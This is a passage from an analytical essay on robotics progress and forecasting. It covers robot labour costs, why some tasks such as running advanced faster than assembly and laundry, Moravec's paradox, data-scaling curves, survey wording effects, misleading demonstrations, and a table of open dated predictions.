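| $30,000 | $35 | $17 | $11 |
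| $15,000 | $33 | $15 | $9 |
| Free | $30 | $12 | $6 |

The worker costs $30 an hour, so even a free robot would only break even if one person could supervise two of them. Price matters a good deal at the $89,000 Figure charges business customers, but cuts below $30,000 save little. Going from two robots per person to five saves about $18 an hour. The table leaves out repairs, electricity and installation, all of which add to the robot's cost.

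The number of robots one person can look after depends on reliability. If each failure takes five minutes to fix, a robot moving 72 parts an hour needs 18 minutes of help an hour at a 95% success rate and less than four at 99%. One person could then look after three robots at 95% or, in principle, sixteen at 99%. So 99% might be good enough in a warehouse, where a dropped box delays nothing else, though it would be far too low beside a car assembly line. Remote help could make lower success rates economical too. The Hindustan Times reports that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots.

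Durability can matter more than price. If the $30,000 robot wore out after 3,000 hours, it would cost $10 an hour to own, the same as a $120,000 robot that lasted the full three years. Fortune's article describes humanoids as fragile and dependent on carefully arranged surroundings.

Falling prices could still help indirectly by easing the shortage of training data. AgiBot expects to gather more data as it sells more robots, according to the Hindustan Times. Today's sales to laboratories and theme parks would then provide some of the training data that factory work needs. That depends on what the robots do there, because a robot that greets visitors all day records very little about how to pick up sheet metal.

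## What separates the tasks that moved fast from those that did not

Two-legged robots went from a slow jog to a faster pace than any human runner in one year, while nobody has yet shown a robot that can build any LEGO set it is given. The table rates all seven tasks on six features that might explain such differences, with the tasks listed roughly from the fastest progress since 2022 to the slowest. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

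| Task | Progress since 2022 | Training data | Simulation | Cost of a failure | Contact with objects | Length | Help from language-model knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a road race | Very fast | As much as the simulator can produce | Very good | Almost nothing in simulation | Only feet on firm ground | Under an hour, one repeated movement | None |
| Following a spoken instruction | Fast | Plentiful text and images | Hardly needed for planning | Usually low | None in the planning | Seconds to minutes | Great |
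| Folding laundry | Fast | Thousands of hours of demonstrations | Poor, improving | Low | Constant but soft | A minute or more per garment | Small |
| Chores in an unfamiliar home | Moderate | Much human video, fewer robot recordings | Poor | Low to moderate | Frequent, mostly soft or loose things | Minutes | Moderate |
| Driving | Moderate | Very plentiful | Good for ordinary traffic, weak for rare events | Very high | None, if all goes well | Minutes to hours | Small so far |
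| Humanoid factory work | Slow | Scarce, tied to one job | Partial | High beside an assembly line | Frequent, often rigid | Seconds per item, all shift | Small |
| Assembly and touch | Slow | Scarce, almost no touch data | Poor | Moderate, since one loose part can spoil the rest | Constant and rigid | Minutes to days | Moderate, for reading plans |

### Contact and the price of mistakes

The amount of contact a task needs tracks progress better than any other column. Running and planning need the least. Folding needs constant contact, but cloth tolerates an error of a centimetre and rigid parts don't. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a separate assessment of mostly different tasks, shows the same pattern. It graded 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI on a scale from early research to production. All three navigation tasks had reached pilot or production use in the real world, but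 of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had. The paper's explanation is that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Driving doesn't fit this pattern. A car that works properly touches nothing but the road, and Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of experience, yet driverless taxis came years late. The difference is how much harm a mistake can do. In Patel's 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, compared driving with washing dishes. A parent might let a child wash dishes alone, since the child can learn from breaking a plate and little harm is done, but nobody would let a teenager learn to drive that way.

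Physical contact and the consequences of failure matter because both affect how many attempts a developer can make and how easily the developer can tell what went wrong. A sprinting policy gets a vast number of simulated attempts, each scored automatically. A folding robot gets only hundreds, but they are easy to repeat and anyone can see whether the shirt is folded. In assembly, the simulator may give the wrong result, and someone has to reset the real parts after each attempt. Companies developing self-driving cars cannot let them learn by crashing on public roads.

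The other columns explain the difference less well. A task's length in minutes explains little, because a half-marathon repeats one stride and the robots that built the brick Great Wall worked for 15 hours. The number of different steps that depend on each other probably matters more. Knowledge from language models helped robots greatly with following instructions but not with running. The Substack writer ameliakmichael says robot progress is only weakly tied to progress in the most capable general models, because robotics laboratories mainly scale their own models on their own data, and small vision-language models already handle commands and object recognition well enough. Anthropic found that its best general models still could not control a humanoid without a separate, pretrained movement policy.

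Progress also depends on how much the developer can arrange the surroundings, but the table has no column for this because it varies within each task. A robot from the startup Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help, at a 99.4% success rate and about 60% of human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The table marks this kind of rigid, precise contact as slow, but CATL's robots do one connector job in one factory. Neither result is much evidence of how well robots would handle a mixed basket of clothes or an unfamiliar set of parts.

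Seven tasks are too few to settle the matter by counting. Suppose three of them count as fast. A feature that singled out three tasks at random would pick exactly those three one time in 35. With six unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches by luck is

1 − (34/35)⁶ ≈ 16%.

Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as removing a robot's force readings or its pretraining, are therefore better evidence than the pattern in the table.

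### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation, now called Moravec's paradox, is much older than the forecasts. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that teaching them to see and move as well as a one-year-old was very hard and perhaps impossible. He attributed the difference to evolution. Large parts of the human brain hold what he called a billion years of experience of sensing and moving, so those skills feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and mistake it for something intrinsically hard.

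In the early 1970s, according to *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, while the best programs for controlling a robot arm took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

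Moravec's paradox fits the 2016 survey group's error of expecting robots to fold laundry decades before machines could produce publishable mathematics, but it doesn't explain why running came first among the physical tasks. Taken literally, the evolutionary explanation implies the opposite order, because animals ran long before any had hands that could fold cloth. Folding and assembly could also count as ancient because they draw on skills such as seeing and grasping, but by that standard every physical task is ancient and the paradox can't rank them. Moravec didn't rank them himself, and listed running robot races alongside light assembly, cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals as uses of a first generation of general-purpose robots, due between about 2000 and 2010.

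In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these uninteresting and discuss the tasks where people and machines differ, so the two kinds of difficulty are bound to look opposed. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the milder claim that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. If so, human difficulty is a poor basis for predicting which robot task comes next.

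Narayanan's counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Deep learning's main ideas dated from the 1980s but weren't practical until chips got faster. He warns that a similar breakthrough in robotics could come without much notice.

Narayanan also suggests that AI's uneven progress depends on whether anything can check the answer. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. This explains more of the robot record than the paradox does. Mathematics and running both advanced quickly because software can check a formal proof and a simulator can check a stride. No simulator can yet reliably predict whether a peg will go into its hole. Narayanan drew a stronger conclusion, that superhuman reasoning is a myth, but AI's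 mathematical results in 2026 count against it.

### Data

The shortage of robot data explains progress on household chores well. Besides Figure's test in 30 homes, the best controlled evidence comes from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), its researchers recorded more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks without a robot, using a handheld gripper that carries a camera. In one experiment, they pretrained copies of the same model on different shares of a 20,000-hour portion of these recordings, then gave every copy the same further training on robots. They tested the copies on four chores, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects that were not in their training data.

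The robots succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, and 75% with 20,000 hours. On the shoes, which need the most careful contact, success rose from zero to 75%. Doubling the model's size to 10 billion parameters helped less, raising success from 75% to 79%.

Running, however, needed only a few minutes of recorded human motion. Counting simulated practice as data would make the data explanation fit running, but it would then be about which tasks engineers can simulate. Driving doesn't fit the data explanation either, since driverless cars had far more real-world data than any other robot and still arrived later than forecast.

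### Hardware

Better motors and cooling help explain why the running records fell in 2026 rather than 2021, and crude touch sensors help explain why assembly lags. But Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robotics has lacked intelligence rather than hardware.

If a person steering a robot remotely can do a job that its own software can't, the hardware is good enough for that job. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, almost certainly with people controlling them, and Understanding AI concludes that only the software kept them from tending bar on their own. Figure's and Xiaomi's experiments also support Hausman and Springenberg, because success rose sevenfold in one and nearly threefold in the other with no change to the robot. But when Physical Intelligence's operators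 steered a pair of industrial arms to fold T-shirts, they did no better than its model, so the arms or the controls may have been the limit there. A person would also struggle with jobs that need fingertips if they had to use the same gripper, which has no sense of touch.

### Money and computing power

Robots that handle objects may lag only because money and talent came late. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models used about 1% as much training computation as the largest AI models in other fields. The table compares some of its estimates with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

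| Model | Date | Training computation, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, Google's first vision-language-action model | July 2023 | 1.8 times |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 0.2 times |
| GR00T-N1.5, Nvidia's robot model | June 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Grok 4, a general model from xAI | July 2025 | 1,600 times |

These figures include the computation that went into any language or vision model the robot model was built on. For GR00T-N1.5, the robot-specific part was about a sixth of the total.

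Epoch AI doubts that a lack of investment explains why robot manipulation systems were trained with so much less computing power than general models. Many of the strongest manipulation systems came from the same laboratories that trained very large general models, so these laboratories could have used more computing power but chose not to. Epoch AI thinks they had too little robot data to make use of it, and that hardware may also have held them back. If so, progress could speed up once the data arrives, because the computing power is already available. Comparing RT-2 with π0.5 supports this explanation, since π0.5, the later model, did chores in unfamiliar homes with about a ninth of the computation.

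Some of the talent was already in place. Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that most of Physical Intelligence's seven founders had already worked together at Google DeepMind. In his view, they lacked an industrial effort to collect and select data, which research laboratories aren't set up to run.

Robotics companies have since raised large sums. Related headlines in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) mention $1.4 billion for Skild AI, which is building one model for many kinds of robot, and $140 million for China's X Square Robot. Money pays for operators, robots and recordings, so it probably explains some of the acceleration in laundry and chores since 2024. It doesn't explain the order in which tasks advanced. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, but driving still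 took longer than promised. The sprinting policy trained in 15 hours on eight graphics cards.

### Scaling or engineering

Roboticists disagree about what to do next. Levine and others expect robots to follow the path of language models, in which one large model learns from broad data and then improves as people use it. Levine told Patel that the date to watch is the start of this "flywheel", when robots are useful enough for people to want them and their work produces the data for the next version. He hoped something would be in use within one or two years. He agreed to a median estimate of five years, or about 2030, for a robot that could run a household by itself.

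In response to the history of driverless cars, Levine argues that 2025 was a much better year to start than 2009. Perception systems now cope with unfamiliar scenes, many household mistakes can be fixed, and language models supply common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. People can also correct a robot in ordinary words instead of steering its arms. By May 2026 he thought basic movements were improving so fast that judgement was becoming the harder problem. In a test he described to Heater, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. He welcomed the shift from movement problems to judgement problems because researchers can apply language-model methods to mistakes of judgement.

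Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who described the 100,000-year data gap, said that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years" (UC Berkeley News interview, carried by The Robot Report in September 2025). He argues that developers should use physics, mathematics and models of the surroundings to make a robot good enough to sell, then collect data while it works. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, whose robots sort parcels. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also recommends combining AI with proven engineering, and warns that simulations tend to favour the situations they were prepared for.

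The two camps agree that working robots should collect data, but they disagree about how useful that data is. Goldberg's example is a robot that sorts parcels all day. Levine thinks a very repetitive job may teach a model little after a few hours, and looks for work that a robot can do fairly well but that keeps producing new problems. His company's trials include folding boxes at a chocolate factory and making coffee for its office. If Levine is right, a large fleet of parcel sorters won't lead to a household robot. But his approach requires robots that are both general and reliable enough to get the jobs that would teach them, and Goldberg's view implies that such robots may never exist.

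Both sides have evidence. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest handling tasks now starts from a pretrained model. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a pretrained model adapted to each task matched or beat single-task specialists on nearly all of them. Goldberg's side can point to the handling and navigation robots already in commercial use, which are mostly purpose-built systems doing simpler jobs, and to conventional planning software that beat a general model by a wide margin at building with Duplo. But Goldberg has sometimes been too pessimistic. He said no robot could pick up a wine glass, but by early 2026 Figure had shown one moving glasses between a sink, a dishwasher and a cupboard.

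How quickly more data reduces failures could decide much of this. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), an analysis of 327 papers, found that robot performance improves with data, model size and computing power along a power law, a curve on which each doubling brings a fixed proportional gain. Xiaomi's results fit such a curve. Failures fell from 47% at 2,500 hours to 25% at 20,000, so each doubling removed about a fifth of them:

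failure rate ≈ 25% × (hours ÷ 20,000)^(−0.304).

Extending the curve gives these amounts of data.

| Success rate in unfamiliar places | Hours of recordings |
|---|---|
| 75% (measured) | 20,000 |
| 90% | about 400,000 |
| 95% | about 4 million |
| 99% | about 800 million |

The last row equals about 90,000 years, close to Goldberg's figure, but the match is a coincidence because his estimate measures reading time. The row also extrapolates fifteen doublings from three, measured on four chores, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. The nearer rows are easier to check because Xiaomi already has 100,000 hours, where the curve predicts about 85%.

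On these numbers, recordings alone could make a robot helpful around the house within a few years, but not dependable. Levine expects robots that practise and learn from corrections to improve faster than the curve, and one general model to eventually outperform specialised systems at their own jobs. Goldberg's view implies that general robots will fall short of the reliability customers need, and that the robots that sell will be narrow ones that rely heavily on conventional engineering. A robot that runs ordinary households unaided before September 2035 would prove Goldberg wrong. If none exists by then, five years after Levine's median date, that would be strong evidence against the scaling camp's timetable, though not against its method.

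## Why forecasts about robots go wrong

Levine and Goldberg disagree about how robots will learn, but forecasts also go wrong for more ordinary reasons. The predicted date may depend on the wording of the question, or the forecaster may have trusted a misleading video or had something to sell.

### The wording of the question

When the 2023 survey asked respondents how many years it would take to reach an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task, the answer was 17 years. When it asked for the chance by fixed years instead, the answers implied 34 years. The published median of 24 years, or 2047, combines the two. Grace and colleagues also got later dates from the second question in 2016 and 2022.

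The years listed in the question may cause the gap. People asked for the probability that a task will be achieved within 10, 20 and 40 years may treat 10 as soon and 40 as late and spread their answers across that range, while people asked to name a year have no such guide. If one group expects a task to take ten years and the other expects twice that, their forecasts differ by ten years, which is longer than the 2016 group expected to wait for the laundry or LEGO tasks.

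Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. The 2023 group gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the even chance for every occupation at 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, and the survey team doesn't know why. One possible reason is that respondents had to estimate dates for four individual jobs before estimating one for all jobs. Surgery was one of the four, and the group's date for it came after 2047, which conflicts with its forecast for all tasks.

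People who report a survey can also present its answers as answers to a different question. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the institute asked experts what percentage of their panel would, at the end of 2030, call AI progress slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% for "rapid" despite giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

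Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also use judgement when they fit a curve to each answer and when they combine the curves. For the Atari task in the 2016 survey, a different method moved the forecast date by about eight years.

### Who answers, and what they find hard

None of the conferences and journals from which the 2023 survey drew its respondents specialises in robots. Forecasts from researchers at the four venues added that year differed from the others' by only about three weeks for laundry and about a month for the 5 km race. The choice of AI venues therefore probably mattered little, but roboticists might still have answered differently. People who work in industry were also underrepresented, although companies now make many of the largest collections of robot training data. In the team's sample, industry researchers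 were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

AI researchers may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name one of the last jobs that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. Management and the arts completed the top five, which did not include building, repair or cleaning. Respondents also expected machines to take longer to replace AI researchers than surgeons.

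Roboticists also misjudge progress in physical skills. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". A backflip looks impressive because few people can do one. At China's Spring Festival Gala in 2025, Unitree's humanoid robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. A year later they performed martial arts with jumps and backflips, without remote control. The improvement was real, but it is a poor basis for predicting when a robot will pack boxes, which takes a different skill.

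Most forecasters are also too sure of themselves. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) analysed readers' answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including whether people could buy a robot to do their laundry. Readers gave ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be, when about nine in ten should have. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions.

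### What a demonstration leaves out

At the October 2024 event where Tesla's robots served drinks, Elon Musk told the audience that "Optimus is not a canned video. It's not walled off." Both statements could be true even though people were almost certainly controlling the robots remotely. Viewers can be misled even when they see a robot in person.

A film can mislead even when the robot acts alone and nobody edits the footage. Suppose a robot succeeds in only 5% of its attempts. The chance of getting at least one success in 59 attempts is

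1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

If each attempt takes two minutes, the company would have its film after about two hours. Speeding up the film also hides how slow the robot is. Physical Intelligence's robots took four to ten times as long as a person on most of the household tasks in Benjie Holson's first list, so at eight times normal speed many of them would look about as quick as a human. Holson's rules require uncut video at normal speed, but they don't limit the number of takes.

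A video also doesn't show how much teaching the robot needed. Physical Intelligence's researchers told Holson they had peeled many oranges while teaching their robot. A viewer who sees it peel one orange can't tell whether it would need as much teaching to peel a grapefruit.

### Forecasters with something to sell

Many of the people who predict when robots will be ready also sell them or need investors to fund their development. An early date can attract money and staff, and missing it often does them little harm. Tesla kept announcing targets for Optimus after missing earlier ones. Excitement about robots can also raise a company's value quickly. Unitree's shares rose by more than 400% on their first day of trading in August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

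Self-interest doesn't always make a forecast wrong, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about when advanced AI might arrive, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, professional-level forecasters and the public had all been too cautious. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

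That rule, which multiplies the promised time by up to three, works less well for robots. For the driverless-car promises of 2017, it would extend a 2019 date to 2023 at the latest, yet none of the promises that had fallen due had come true by January 2026. The outcome for Optimus is less clear. In July 2024 Musk hoped for high production of the robot for other companies in 2026, about two years away, and the rule allows until 2030. One possible reason the rule works less well for robots is that software companies can test an unreleased model on thousands of problems in a day, while a robot company with a good prototype may still not know how often it fails.

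### No shared test

People who forecast software progress can extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but few robotics scores are comparable across years or laboratories. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time in the company's own tests on familiar cases, while a version with extra training on simulated Duplo bricks scored from 82% down to 2% as the builds got harder. A forecaster can do little with these numbers without knowing what each test involved.

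Each existing kind of robot test has a drawback. Simulators are cheap and repeatable but tend to overestimate how well a robot will perform in reality. FurnitureBench uses real robots but needs expensive equipment and covers only assembly. RoboChallenge has more variety, but developers have to submit their models and wait for its staff to run them.

VLA-REPLICA, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues that includes counting button presses, is meant to give laboratories a real-world test they can run themselves. The equipment costs about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. Before each trial, the tester lays a reference picture over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. The team supplies 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, so every model gets the same extra training.

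| Model | Tasks like the training examples (50 trials) | Changed tasks (40 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 35% |
| π0 | 34% | 30% |
| SmolVLA, a smaller model | 26% | 30% |
| X-VLA | 14% | 7.5% |

The changes were small, such as a green bowl instead of a red one or a different number of lifts. π0.5 folded the towel in all five trials but stacked one block on another in only two of five. With so few trials, its true success rates could be around 14 points higher or lower than those in the table.

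Somebody with no experience of the test built a copy at another location to check whether it would give the same results. Four models averaged 49% on five familiar tasks in the original and 48% in the copy. On three changed tasks, they averaged 55% and 50%. Huang and colleagues chose tasks with high success rates for this comparison, which makes sense because two setups would agree trivially on a task that every robot fails. The benchmark covers only tabletop work with one cheap arm, but a few years of scores would give forecasters a trend to extend, at least for that kind of work.

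### Software and robots compared

Forecasters did well on software when they had an existing score to start from and had to predict only a year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
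| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters did worse on effects in the wider world. For example, they expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests this was because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, which seems to include physical tasks. But none of the survey's questions was about robots, so their good record doesn't show how well they can predict when household robots will arrive.

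Over longer periods, the researcher surveys have missed by more years on software than on robots. The 2016 group's date for the Putnam contest was more than twenty years too late. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, four years later than the 2023 group's. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. The 2016 group's robot dates were about two years too late for the race and, so far, two years too early for LEGO and four years too early for laundry. Because the software dates were mostly too late, a forecaster can correct for the error by moving every date earlier. Doing the same for robots would have improved the forecast for running but made those for laundry and LEGO worse.

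Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has two questions that allow a rough comparison. The first is about when a "weakly general" AI system will appear, and its conditions don't require a robot. The second is about a "general" system, and its conditions are harder and include a physical one.

| Estimate made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
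| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The gap between the two dates fell from over five and a half years to just over three. The forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but the general system also has to pass a demanding conversation test and show expertise in many fields, so something other than the robot condition may have moved its date. Neither estimate is very stable. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported that the date for the weaker system had moved from 2050 to October 2042 and then to January 2026, which has now passed.

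Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires the system to be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions. This is easier than the survey's LEGO task in several ways. The robot has to build one model instead of any set, it may use whatever hardware suits the job, and a single demonstration is enough. The question sets no time limit for assembly, so the robot could take a month. Because the system must meet every condition, forecasters who gave an even chance of general AI by November 2030 must think there is at least an even chance that a robot will have built the car by then.

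### Forecasts still open

These are some of the dated claims that nobody can mark yet.

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | What will be hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" | 1 January 2036 | "Pathetic" has no threshold |
| Brooks | Without new types of mechanical systems, walking humanoids will be "too unsafe to be in close proximity to real humans" | 1 January 2036 | What counts as a new type |
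| Brooks | Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the US, and "No one else matters" | 1 January 2036 | How much success by Tesla would refute it |
| Sergey Levine | Even chance of a robot that can run a household by itself | About 2030 | Which chores, in whose home |
| Ken Goldberg | No humanoid surgeons or butlers in two years, five years "or even 10 years" | September 2035 | How much a butler has to do |
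| Alex Gajewski | A robot "capable of assembling its own siblings in less than two years" | Autumn 2028 | Which parts it starts with, and who helps |
| Tesla | 20,000 Optimus robots a week | End of 2027 | Little, if Tesla publishes its output |
| 1X | First US deliveries of NEO | End of 2026 | Little |
| 2022 survey | Even chance of folding laundry like a shop worker and of building any LEGO set | 2027 | Whether a laboratory could do it within a year |
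| 2023 survey | Even chance that AI can "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans" | 2040 | Whether it must pass an inspection |

The companies' targets are the easiest to check but the least informative about what robots can do. Gajewski's claim would be far more important, but it could mean anything from bolting ready-made arms onto a body to making the motors as well. Brooks names a measure for driverless cars, how often people have to intervene, but Waymo doesn't publish it.

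### A forecast that can be scored

Levine's forecast of a robot that can run a household by itself is worth rewriting because much depends on it and two fair-minded people could disagree about whether it had come true. The version below covers only part of running a household, and Levine has not endorsed it.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Clear the table after a meal for four and load the dishwasher, put away everything left on the living-room floor, and wash, dry and fold one load of laundry |
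| Place | 100 lived-in homes, picked at random from volunteers, where the maker has never collected data |
| Speed | Everything finished within four hours of one spoken request |
| Success rate | All three chores complete, with nothing broken, in at least 90 of the 100 homes, with one attempt in each |
| Human help | None after the request, whether by remote control, coaching or moving objects out of the way |
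| Judge | A named university laboratory with no stake in a robot company, which films and publishes every attempt |
| Dates | 15% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 80% by the end of 2035 |

Allowing one attempt per home stops the maker from filming until something works. Testing in 90 homes makes luck unlikely to decide the result. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has less than a 1% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 95% has about a 99% chance. Prototypes may enter, so the forecast is about what robots can do, not what they cost. If no company enters a robot, the judge should count the forecast as unmet, since otherwise a company could avoid a bad result by staying away.

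Levine gave only the middle date. The other two probabilities are invented, but a forecast needs something like them, because a single 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Averaged over the three dates, these probabilities would score 0.10 if a robot first passed between 2029 and 2035, 0.34 if one passed before 2029, and 0.30 if none had passed by the end of 2035.
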